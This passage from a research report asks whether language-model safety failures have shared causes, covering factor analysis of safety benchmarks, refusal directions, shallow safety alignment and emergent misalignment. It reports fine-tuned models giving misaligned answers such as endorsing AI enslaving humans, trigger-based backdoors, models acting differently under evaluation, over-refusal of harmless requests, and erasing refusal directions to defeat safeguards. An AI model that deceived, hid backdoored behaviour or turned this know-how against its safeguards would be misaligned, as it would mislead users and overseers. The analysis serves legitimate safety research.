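| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | Eight benchmarks of refusal, over-refusal and truthfulness | One factor 47%, two 69%, three 77% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 configurations of 16 models | Harmful requests in 18 categories and ten languages | First eigenvalue 7.4 times the second |

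Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study tested. Every MultiJail prompt tests whether a model refuses. The benchmarks in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study that mainly test refusal also correlate with each other, and models' abilities on two of them, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlate at 0.89. The extra factors appear when the tests also include truthfulness. A benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful falls at the opposite end of the refusal factor, because models that refuse more tend to do worse on it.

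Petrova and Burden tested an even wider range of behaviours and still found one dominant component. Some of the behaviours are near-duplicates ("deception" and "strategic deception" correlate at 0.93), which raises the first component's share. The rubric also reserves the top grade for replies that are both appropriate and helpful, so it combines qualities that separate benchmarks would measure individually. A single judge graded all the replies, and although its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters, the judge and the humans seldom picked out the same faults. If the judge's scores partly reflected a general impression of each reply, the behaviours would look more alike than they are.

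The MultiJail result is the most relevant for a developer comparing failures on fraud, weapons and self-harm, and it favours a shared factor. After Zhang and colleagues allowed for each model's overall ability, the remaining correlation between prompts averaged 0.027 within a harm category and 0.004 between categories, so knowing that two prompts were both about theft added very little information.

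However, the 61 configurations are only 16 models, each run at up to four randomness settings, and the same model behaves almost identically at different settings. Sixteen of the configurations are versions of Grok, some of which failed far more often than anything else in the study. One model family that fails more on every topic is enough to make failure rates correlate across topics. When the researchers refitted their statistical model with one configuration for each of the 16 models, the safety rankings hardly changed, but this doesn't show whether the single factor would still appear.

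### How random failures hide a shared factor

Random variation in individual replies weakens the correlations between categories, so a shared factor can be present but hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues showed this by simulating replies from models that differed on one factor. The first component recovered 24% of the variance with one reply per prompt, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with thirty.

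Simple arithmetic gives similar figures. If the factor accounts for a share s of the variance in single replies, averaging k replies leaves the factor alone and divides the noise by k, so the share becomes

ks / (1 + (k − 1)s).

With s = 0.24, this comes to 76% for ten replies and 90% for thirty.

A team that tests each prompt once could therefore find weak correlations between categories and wrongly conclude that its models have many local defects. Zhang and colleagues ran the MultiJail prompts ten times but the XSafety prompts only once, so some of the drop in the eigenvalue ratio, from 7.37 on MultiJail to 3.31 on XSafety, may reflect noise rather than additional factors. Averaging over many prompts in a category also reduces noise, which is one reason studies that compare category scores can find strong correlations with few repeated runs.

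### Separating the shared part of a failure from the local part

Having found one dominant factor, Zhang and colleagues extended the two-parameter formula to several languages. The probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is

P = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)]),

where σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the same curve as before. The terms in the first inner bracket describe the model, and those in the second describe the difficulty of the test.

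| Term | What it measures | Where a problem would lie |
|---|---|---|
| θⱼ | The model's robustness over all prompts | The whole model |
| δⱼL | How the model's robustness in this language differs from its robustness in English | One language in one model |
| βᵢ | The prompt's difficulty in English | One prompt, for all models |
| γL | The extra difficulty of the language | One language, for all models |
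| τᵢL | The extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | One prompt in one language, for all models |
| αᵢ | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | None (it scales the other terms) |

In English, where δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, a model with θ = 1.5 has a 95% probability of responding safely to a prompt with β = 0 and α = 2. If δ is −0.3 and γ is 0.2 in Swahili, that probability falls to 88%, and it falls by a similar amount for other prompts. If this prompt also has a τ of 1.5 in Swahili, the probability falls to 27%. Raising θ would make safe responses more likely for every prompt in every language, whereas a large τ indicates a problem specific to one prompt in one language.

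Examiners call a gap like τ differential item functioning, which means that a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. For example, a mathematics question about baseball scores may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game, even though they are just as good at mathematics.

In this formula, θ is the systemic part of a failure and τ is the local part. Because τ is the same for every model in the study, it can capture that a prompt is unusually hard in Bengali, but not that one developer's model has a gap in the theft category. Finding such a gap would require another term for how a given model performs on a given category.

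Many of the largest gaps came from faults in the test. The largest values of τ all belong to a request for help with hot-wiring a car. Its Bengali translation asks how to warm up a car, so many of the "unsafe" replies may have been harmless. Among the 100 largest gaps, theft has the highest average τ, at 4.02 over 18 combinations of prompt and language. The hot-wiring prompt accounts for at least eight of the 18, and without those eight the average would be about 2.1, lower than for most other categories. A team that saw only the category average might have written training examples about theft instead of improving the translation.

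Translation quality accounts for only about 1% of the variation in τ, so it doesn't explain most of the gaps. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps and judged that 12 involved a concept foreign to the culture or sounded less threatening in the other language.

The δ terms are more useful for diagnosing a particular model. The Grok configurations failed on 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, so extra safety training in less common languages would not have targeted their weakest language.

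Separating γ from τ requires assumptions, because adding 0.5 to every τ for Swahili and subtracting 0.5 from γ would leave every prediction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages, and held τ close to zero for those prompts. In simulations that imitated the real data, between 3% and 27% of the chosen anchors were unsuitable, depending on how many prompts had gaps. When half of all prompts were harder in the other language and none were easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were unsuitable, which is worse than picking at random.

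### Patterns that don't fit a model's overall level

A person-fit statistic can help with the model-specific gaps that τ leaves out. Examiners use these statistics to catch cheating and careless answering. They estimate a test-taker's overall ability, then calculate how probable the exact pattern of passes and failures is at that level.

Suppose models of a certain ability have a 90%, 80%, 30% and 20% chance of passing four prompts, respectively. One model passes the two easy prompts and fails the two hard ones, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 40%. Another fails the easy prompts and passes the hard ones, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.12%. Both pass two of the four prompts, so if the prompts discriminate equally, both receive the same ability estimate. The statistic l_z is calculated by taking the logarithm of the pattern's probability, subtracting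 the logarithm's expected value at that ability and dividing by its standard deviation. It is about 0.9 for the first model and −4.4 for the second.

This corresponds closely to the difference between local and systemic weaknesses. A model that is a little worse at everything has a lower θ, but its l_z should look normal. A model that handles difficult prompts on most topics but fails easy ones about self-harm should have a strongly negative l_z. The statistic doesn't identify the category, so an analyst still has to compare expected and observed failures in each one. Because the expected failures account for each prompt's difficulty, this comparison is a finer version of hospitals' adjustment for how ill their patients are.

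Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested l_z on a different problem, detecting models that change their behaviour under evaluation. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible on all prompts, only in the model's weakest harm category, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the threshold to flag 10% of ordinary models.

| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs that l_z flagged |
|---|---|
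| Its weakest category only | 28 of 31 |
| Prompts with the trigger phrase | 29 of 30 |
| All prompts | 11 of 31 |

The statistic therefore detected most changes that affected part of the test but missed most that affected all of it. Comparing the model's θ with an earlier estimate detected 84% of the uniform changes. These results are encouraging for diagnosis, but the experiment made one category artificially safe, whereas a natural local defect makes one category worse and could be much smaller than the change tested. l_z also cannot reveal a gap that all models share, because the software would treat those prompts as difficult.

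### Capability as the shared factor

A factor shared by many safety tests may have little to do with safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised this concern about an earlier generation of models in *Safetywashing*. They calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models from tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

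The pattern did not hold for every benchmark. More capable models did worse on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with a correlation of −0.67. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to measure capability, while tests of how a model tends to behave may not.

Petrova and Burden tested behaviour, and their general factor still correlated at 0.72 with a published capability index. Capability could therefore account for about half of the factor's variance (0.72 squared is 0.52). They had capability scores for only 19 of the models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. If it is 0.72, capability would not explain the whole pattern. Two behaviours that each load 0.8 on the general factor would correlate at 0.64 across all models and at about 0.46 among models of equal capability, provided that capability affects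 them only through that factor.

In the more recent study, resistance to sycophancy groups with the other good behaviours, with a loading of 0.885 on a factor that rises with capability. In the 2024 data, resistance to sycophancy fell as capability rose. The two studies used different tests, so the comparison is rough, but the change may have occurred because developers began to train against sycophancy. If so, the correlations between behaviours depend at least partly on what developers choose to work on.

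Capability tests also share a strong common factor. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single component explains 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that such a factor often stands in for model size. When Kearns used a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved. The same approach could show how much of a general safety factor remains after allowing for size.

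The relationship with capability can also depend on a few models or on the choice of score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared safety benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which models label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. A score that weights safe and unsafe records equally correlated at 0.71 with a general knowledge test. The share of safe records labelled correctly correlated at only 0.16 with the same test, although that correlation had been 0.85 across the first nine models in the study.

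Wang and colleagues had also seen an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The correlation between scores on the two benchmarks was −0.64 across seven models, but 0.02 across 18. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude, positive or negative. A developer looking for common factors across its own last seven models can expect similar chance correlations.

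In the same study, three agent benchmarks ranked the 18 models differently, and a parallel analysis found no common factor. But AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, even after an adjustment for knowledge. With 19 models, the plausible range for that correlation is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the correlation fits the MultiJail result, where a common factor also appeared among tests of refusal. It also suggests that such a factor is more than general knowledge.

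### From differences between models to causes within one

Suppose ten developers each collect separate training examples to repair unrelated gaps on ten topics, including fraud and weapons, and developers with larger budgets repair all ten gaps better. Failure rates on the ten topics would then rise and fall together across the developers' models, and factor analysis would find one dominant factor, which would reflect the developers' budgets. Within any one model, however, better training on fraud would not reduce failures on weapons.

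Petrova and Burden accept that similar training across many behaviours could have produced their result. This is plausible given their rankings, in which the two most recent Claude models came first and second, the three Mistral models came last, and the nine lowest-scoring models all had open weights. Petrova and Burden suggest that closed models scored higher because their developers invested more in safety training and red-teaming.

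A shared factor can also be a style of answering. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), one component explains 47.1% of the variation in models' scores on 45 psychological questionnaires about personality, empathy and other traits. It partly reflects how readily models describe themselves as having experiences, and partly how socially desirable their answers are. A habit of sounding careful could similarly make scores on different safety tests correlate, especially when a language model grades the answers.

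Factor analysis can also miss a shared weakness, because it detects only differences between models. If every model had the same weakness to the same degree, the weakness would produce no correlations, however many categories it affected. Researchers usually remove the most extreme cases before the analysis. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, discarded prompts that every model passed or every model failed. Factor analysis may partly hide a common weakness to adversarial prompts. Resistance to these prompts was the lowest-scoring category for 14 of the 24 models that Petrova and Burden tested, including the top three, but it loads less strongly on the general factor than most other categories.

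Factor analysis also assumes that the same loadings apply to every member of a population. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that "LLM" is an umbrella term for many different architectures, which makes that assumption doubtful. One developer's models might fail mainly because they refuse too little, and another's because they handle Swahili badly. A single set of loadings fitted to all of these models would not accurately describe either developer's models, and could mislead a developer who applied it to its own.

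A common factor across models is therefore a reason to suspect a shared cause in a given model, but developers still need to test that model. Petrova and Burden suggest that training on one behaviour may improve others. A developer can check this by training a copy of the model only on fraud and measuring its failures on weapons and self-harm. If those failures also fall, and the model hasn't simply started to refuse more of everything, the categories share something that training can change. Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence from researchers who have traced refusals on many topics to a single direction in a model's internal activity.

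## How one cause inside a model produces failures in many categories

A developer can look for a shared cause directly by changing something inside a model and seeing which failures change with it. Researchers have done this for the way models refuse harmful requests and for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

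In both areas, researchers treat a model's internal state as a point in space. For each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, which are the point's coordinates. Researchers look for a direction in which the activations differ between, say, harmful and harmless requests. They can then push the state further along that direction, or erase the direction by setting the state's component along it to zero. In two dimensions, erasing the horizontal direction from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

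### A shared direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models and found that a single direction in each model's activations mediates refusal. Erasing it made the models much less likely to refuse harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might strain the body. If refusals on many topics depend on one direction, a weakness in that mechanism could produce failures on every harm topic.

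A second safeguard can hide such a weakness. After a version of this change, the largest Llama 2 model complied with 62.9% of harmful requests on one benchmark, but with only 4.4% when its standard safety instructions were in place.

Later researchers found that more than one direction affects refusal. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, confirmed a dominant refusal direction in Llama 3 8B, but also found smaller ones that represent features such as role-play and hypothetical stories. These can strengthen or weaken the dominant direction, which may be why some weaknesses depend on how a request is framed rather than on its topic. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes families of directions, spanning up to five dimensions, that all control refusal.

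Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) reviews experiments in which jailbreaks suppressed a model's refusal while its activations still represented the request as harmful. A model that fails on every topic may therefore have a problem with either step. If it already recognises harmful requests, more examples of them would probably help less.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal. Some involved safety topics such as hate speech and crime, and others involved incomplete questions or tasks the model couldn't do. Each kind had its own direction. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. If each direction had one shared part and one unrelated private part, a cosine of 0.5 would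 mean the shared part accounts for half of the direction's squared length. Some of the similarity may come from the method, because the researchers measured ten of the 11 directions against the same pool of harmless prompts.

Adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the directions mainly changed the style of refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information. Erasing the safety direction had a more selective effect. Refusals on safety topics collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories. The safety topics therefore appear to share a mechanism that other refusals only partly depend on. This fits the factor-analytic finding that models' failures on different harmful topics tend to rise and fall together.

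### A shared mechanism that fails in some languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that a refusal direction taken from one language works in others, provided the model's safety training is effective in the source language. Yet translating a harmful request can get it past a model's safeguards. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) attributes this to activations that often fail to separate harmful from harmless prompts outside English. On this explanation, the refusal mechanism is available in those languages, but the signal that should trigger it is weak.

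The newer study extended the test to languages with little training data. Directions from English and Belarusian worked broadly across languages, while those from Bashkir and Tajik had little or no effect in any language. If a model recognises harm poorly in Tajik, its failures will look local when a log is sorted by language, but systemic when the log's Tajik conversations are sorted by topic.

Models also differ in how close their safety features lie to their language features. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) studied three models in eight languages using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many simpler features. In a Llama and a Qwen model, the features most associated with safe or harmful replies lay close to those that identify the language, especially in the later layers. In a Gemma model, the two sets were largely separate. Altering safety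 features sometimes also changed the language of the replies, in one case completely. The study covered only one model per family and the top five features per language, so it can't show which arrangement is typical. But it gives developers a reason not to assume that a safety repair that left other behaviour unchanged in one model will do the same in theirs.

### Safety that depends on the first few words

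Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found another weakness that many categories share in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of misuse, to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then took the version without safety training and started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", which reduced harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%.

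Most of the effect of safety training could therefore come from the first few words of a reply. Further into a harmful reply, models with and without safety training behaved much more alike, so an attack that got past the opening had a good chance of success. Qi and colleagues argue that this explains several attacks that look unrelated, including some that alter the prompt and others that retrain the model. A team that sorted its log by technique would see separate weaknesses and might patch them one by one.

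*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows that a model recognizes harm more clearly as a harmful reply continues past its opening, although this was easy to detect only when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open a model's turn. The model seems to have the information it needs to stop, but ordinary safety training makes little use of it.

The shallowness also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged method with a standard one on three models and found that the staged method suppressed unsafe continuations 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. This fits Deming's view that management can reduce a common cause by changing the process.

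### Emergent misalignment

In the refusal examples, the weakness comes from the general way developers train for safety. But emergent misalignment can start with a single dataset. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that it did not mention.

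The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o never did. For example, the resulting model asserted that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The rate was about 50% with GPT-4.1, and the effect was nearly absent in weaker models.

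Betley and colleagues ran three controls, and none of them produced similar behaviour.

| Training data | What the control tests |
|---|---|
| Secure code for similar tasks | Whether any fine-tuning on code has this effect |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | Whether the effect is only a loss of refusal |
| The same insecure code, requested by the user for a purpose such as teaching | Whether the insecure code is enough by itself |

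The third control is the most informative because the code was identical and only the apparent intent behind it changed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from what the examples imply about the assistant, so examples of secretly sabotaging a user's code teach it something more general than bad programming.

The second control separates emergent misalignment from the refusal mechanism. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned, while models trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests. A red team that only sends harmful requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment, which shows up in answers to harmless questions. The two mechanisms are not fully independent, though. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained models to stop refusing in specific domains,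 such as cybersecurity, and found that this can also lead to emergent misalignment.

It is still unclear why such a narrow lesson spreads to other domains. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* shows that a model can learn the bad behaviour in one domain only, but that the general version is more stable and more efficient. Training may favour the general version because limiting the behaviour to one domain requires the model to learn something extra.

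Several researchers question how broad or robust emergent misalignment is. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the original experiments found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The forum post *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* raises the possibility that some answers scored as misaligned are only the training subject showing up in answers to other questions. Betley and colleagues themselves found a stronger effect when a question's format resembled that of the training data.

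*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the training replies. Nadaf responds that the difference in length was in the data used to correct the model. On that reading, the result weakens claims that developers can easily repair the problem more than it weakens claims that the problem exists.

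### Removing and adding a persona

One explanation is that narrow training strengthens a persona the model could already represent. Nadaf tested this on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before fine-tuning it. The model processed each response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as cautious. The response was identical both times, so any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker.

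Nadaf did this in four domains, including code and sports, and in each found a small set of directions, or subspace, that captured the difference. The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. Nadaf then intervened on this persona subspace in several ways.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
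| Erase the subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice | 0.0% | 27.7% with nothing erased, 27.5% with a random subspace erased |
| Add it to the original model, which has had no bad training | Up to 45.4%, rising with the amount added | None when adding a random direction |
| Block weight changes along it during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with nothing blocked |
| Erase it only after fine-tuning | 36% fewer than before | 1.6% more with a random subspace erased |

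The first two results are stronger evidence than a correlation would be. If bad training strengthened the persona pattern and separately caused misalignment, the two would rise together across models even if neither affected the other, just as developers' budgets can make failure rates on unrelated topics rise together. But in that case, erasing the pattern would have left the rate near 27.7%. Adding the pattern tests whether misalignment produces the pattern instead. The random subspaces make it unlikely that just any disturbance of that kind would have had the same effect. All the comparisons start from one model, so differences between developers can't explain them.

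The third result distinguishes where a behaviour appears from where training creates it. Training adjusts a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its activations. Nadaf prevented adjustments along the persona subspace, using the same projection that had worked on the activations, but misalignment hardly changed, so the weight changes responsible must be able to take other forms. The comparison is imperfect because the activation experiments trained more parts of the model than the weight experiments did. Still, it suggests that finding the direction in which a failure appears isn't enough to identify which weights to repair.

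It is not certain what Nadaf removed. Erasing the subspace during training also eliminated the narrow bad advice, so it may have taken away the model's ability to represent any bad character. The random subspaces had the same number of dimensions but may have mattered less to the model's normal operation. Erasing the persona subspace after training removed only about a third of the misaligned answers, so a trained model may also produce the same behaviour in other ways. Nadaf's code experiments also did not reproduce the result of the educational control. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

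A second set of interventions makes it less likely that the main result is specific to one model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open models that they had fine-tuned on subtly bad medical, legal or security advice. They looked for features that this training had strengthened, such as those active on sarcasm or manipulation. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B, without fine-tuning it on bad advice, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. Weakening a feature in a misaligned Gemma 2 model cut the rate to about 1%. Changing randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

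Only about a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected could induce misalignment. The three strongest in Gemma 2 each produced a different kind of misalignment, from fantasies of being worshipped to rigid rules about gender. The shared cause may therefore be a family of related characters, which would help explain why the failures differ.

Harmful training may also damage the mechanisms a model uses to represent characters in general. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning and 73% after training on insecure code, which may mean its characters had become less nuanced. But the figure was 48% after training on secure code, so more than half of the rise could be a side effect of fine-tuning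 in general. A model could have both this damage and a shift towards a worse character.

### How unevenly one cause spreads

A shared cause doesn't have to produce equal failure rates. Before Nadaf erased the persona subspace, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 58 of 83 test questions and none to the other 25. Most questions received only 12 answers over three random seeds. Even so, if every question had the same 27.7% chance of a bad answer, luck would leave only one or two of them with none. Erasing the subspace brought all 83 to zero, which suggests that the uneven failures had a common route. (Nadaf points out that a general improvement in the model's answers would look the same.)

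Some of the unevenness is present before the bad training begins. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on several narrow datasets and tested them on up to 1,414 ordinary user questions. The activations a question produced before the narrow fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how safe the later answers were. This was true of activations from both the raw model, before any instruction or safety training, and the finished one. The safety scores of the raw model's own answers predicted less. Their correlation with the later scores was only about 0.30, which corresponds to 9% of the variation.

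The training data also matters, because different datasets produced different patterns of failure in the same model. The worst category after bad training therefore depends on both the data and the model's earlier state, and may have little to do with the data's subject.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured the spread more systematically. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test items on the same subject as the training data. This addresses the worry about leakage. To compare behaviours that were common beforehand with rare ones, they divided each increase by the largest increase possible:

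shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model was deceptive in 60% of replies before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards, the shift is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. The table gives the average shifts over the 13 datasets for four of the models.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Hallucination | Discrimination | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
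| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.730 | 0.698 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.406 | 0.333 | 0.080 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

Fine-tuning on the same 13 datasets made Ministral behave worse in nearly every category, while Gemma 4 mainly became more deceptive. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, at 46% to 70% across the models, so Gemma's shift of 0.425 corresponds to a rise of about 13 to 23 percentage points. Even a 13-point rise is nearly twice that of any of its other behaviours, none of which could have risen by more than 7 points. Someone who saw only Gemma's failures would probably look for a local defect in honesty.

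An overall failure rate can hide these differences. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had the same failure rate on the eight questions from the original emergent misalignment research. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The eight models fine-tuned on the insecure-code dataset averaged zero on those questions, but the dataset shifted discrimination by 0.18.

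Some differences between the models may have causes other than susceptibility. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general capability, so some of its failures may be plain mistakes. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method may have left much of it untouched. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so the profiles might also change if the training were repeated.

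### Breadth of failure and breadth of origin

These experiments distinguish breadth of failure from breadth of origin, which are often hard to tell apart in a table of failures. Breadth of failure is the number of categories in which a model fails. Breadth of origin is how much of the development process the cause involves, from a single dataset to the whole training method. Either can be broad or narrow regardless of the other.

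| | Failures in one or a few categories | Failures in most categories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow origin | Too few training examples about self-harm | 6,000 examples of insecure code |
| Broad origin | Weak refusal training, in a product whose output filter catches everything except fraud | Safety training that affects only the first few words of a reply |

Emergent misalignment is a systemic weakness with a special cause. It is systemic because a model's persona affects its answers on many subjects, and its cause is special because it is one identifiable disturbance in an otherwise ordinary training process. Deming's chart of 20 workers suggests a different pairing, in which local defects have special causes and systemic weaknesses have common causes.

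Two models could each fail 6% of their tests in all ten categories for different reasons. Suppose the first has weak refusal training, and the second had sound training until somebody added a contaminated batch of coding examples. The first model's developer needs a better training method. The second model's developer could retrain from the last good copy without the batch, and would gain little from redesigning a method that was working. In Deming's terms, removing the batch would return the process to the level it was already capable of.

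A developer can distinguish these histories by repeating the last stage of training without the suspect data. A better test keeps the same prompts and replaces the bad answers with good ones, as Domingues and colleagues did for 12 of their 13 datasets. If the failures disappear, the bad answers caused them; otherwise, the cause lies in the fine-tuning itself or in an earlier stage.

Failures in a single category are just as ambiguous. Gemma 4's rise in deception came from datasets on many subjects, most of them unrelated to deception. A broad change can also go undetected in a test. Betley and colleagues trained models to be misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. A test set without the trigger would show no failures in any category. Some repairs leave emergent misalignment hidden in a similar way.

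## When patching single failure types helps and when it backfires

Patching is usually the quickest response to a failure, because a developer can add training examples or adjust a filter long before anyone knows the cause. Sometimes that is the right decision, but it can also leave the model no better, or make it worse in a way that the next round of tests doesn't reveal. Deming's funnel experiment shows how a sensible-looking correction can backfire.

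### Deming's funnel

An operator drops marbles through a funnel on to a sheet of paper, aiming at a target. Even when the funnel stands exactly over the target, the marbles scatter around it. Minitab's *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment* describes four rules for placing the funnel before the next drop. If σ² is the variance of the scatter under a fixed funnel, the rules have these results:

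| Rule | Where the operator puts the funnel | Variance around the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves it over the target | σ² |
| 2 | Moves it from its present position by the last error, in the opposite direction | 2σ² |
| 3 | Puts it as far from the target as the last marble, on the opposite side | Grows by σ² with every drop |
| 4 | Puts it directly over the last marble | Grows by σ² with every drop |

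Rule 2 is probably the one a conscientious operator would choose. To see why it doubles the variance, let e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on be the disturbances, meaning how far each marble lands from the point below the funnel. The first marble lands at e₁, so the operator moves the funnel to −e₁. The second marble then lands at e₂ − e₁. Correcting that error moves the funnel from −e₁ to −e₂, and the third marble lands at e₃ − e₂. Every later error is likewise the current disturbance minus the previous one. If the disturbances are independent, their variances add, which gives 2σ². Correcting only half of each error still increases the variance, to 4/3 σ².

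The Deming Institute lists everyday examples of this tampering, such as changing a company's policy because of the latest employee survey. Rule 4 has a counterpart in software releases. If a developer compares each new version of a model only with the previous one, every change can seem acceptably small while the model drifts far from the original standard.

### Disturbances that persist

The doubling depends on the disturbances being independent. MacGregor (1990) replied in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* that independent disturbances are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where engineers had actively adjusted their processes for decades with excellent results. In a chemical plant, for example, an unusually wet delivery of raw material may affect the product for hours, so an error at noon helps predict the error at one o'clock.

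If successive disturbances correlate at r, the variance under rule 2 is

σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2(1 − r)σ².

This is less than σ² only when r is above one half. An operator who knows r can do better by correcting only the predictable part, moving the funnel to −re₁ after the first drop instead of −e₁. The variance is then (1 − r²)σ², which is never more than σ².

| Correlation r | Variance if the operator corrects the whole error | Variance if the operator corrects the predictable part |
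|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 0.25 | 1.50σ² | 0.94σ² |
| 0.5 | 1.00σ² | 0.75σ² |
| 0.75 | 0.50σ² | 0.44σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.20σ² | 0.19σ² |

Deming's advice to leave the funnel alone is right when r is zero, but becomes harmful as r approaches 1. The operator can't estimate r from a single drop, so they have to watch the process for a while before adjusting it.

### How far a language model resembles the funnel

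The closest match is the strictness of a model's refusals. Suppose a developer makes refusal training stricter whenever weekly tests show more harmful replies than usual, and relaxes it whenever users complain more than usual about needless refusals. If the weekly differences are due to chance, the developer is following something like rule 2, and the model will swing between too strict and too lenient more than if the developer had left it alone.

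Rerunning failed prompts shows how often the failures recur. If p is the average failure rate and two runs of the same prompt correlate at r, a prompt that has failed once will fail again with probability p + r(1 − p). With an average failure rate of 5%, that probability is 5% when failures are completely random (r = 0), 52.5% when r is 0.5 and 90.5% when r is 0.9. A recurrent failure therefore gives a patch something stable to correct, but a random failure would probably not have happened again on the next run even without a patch.

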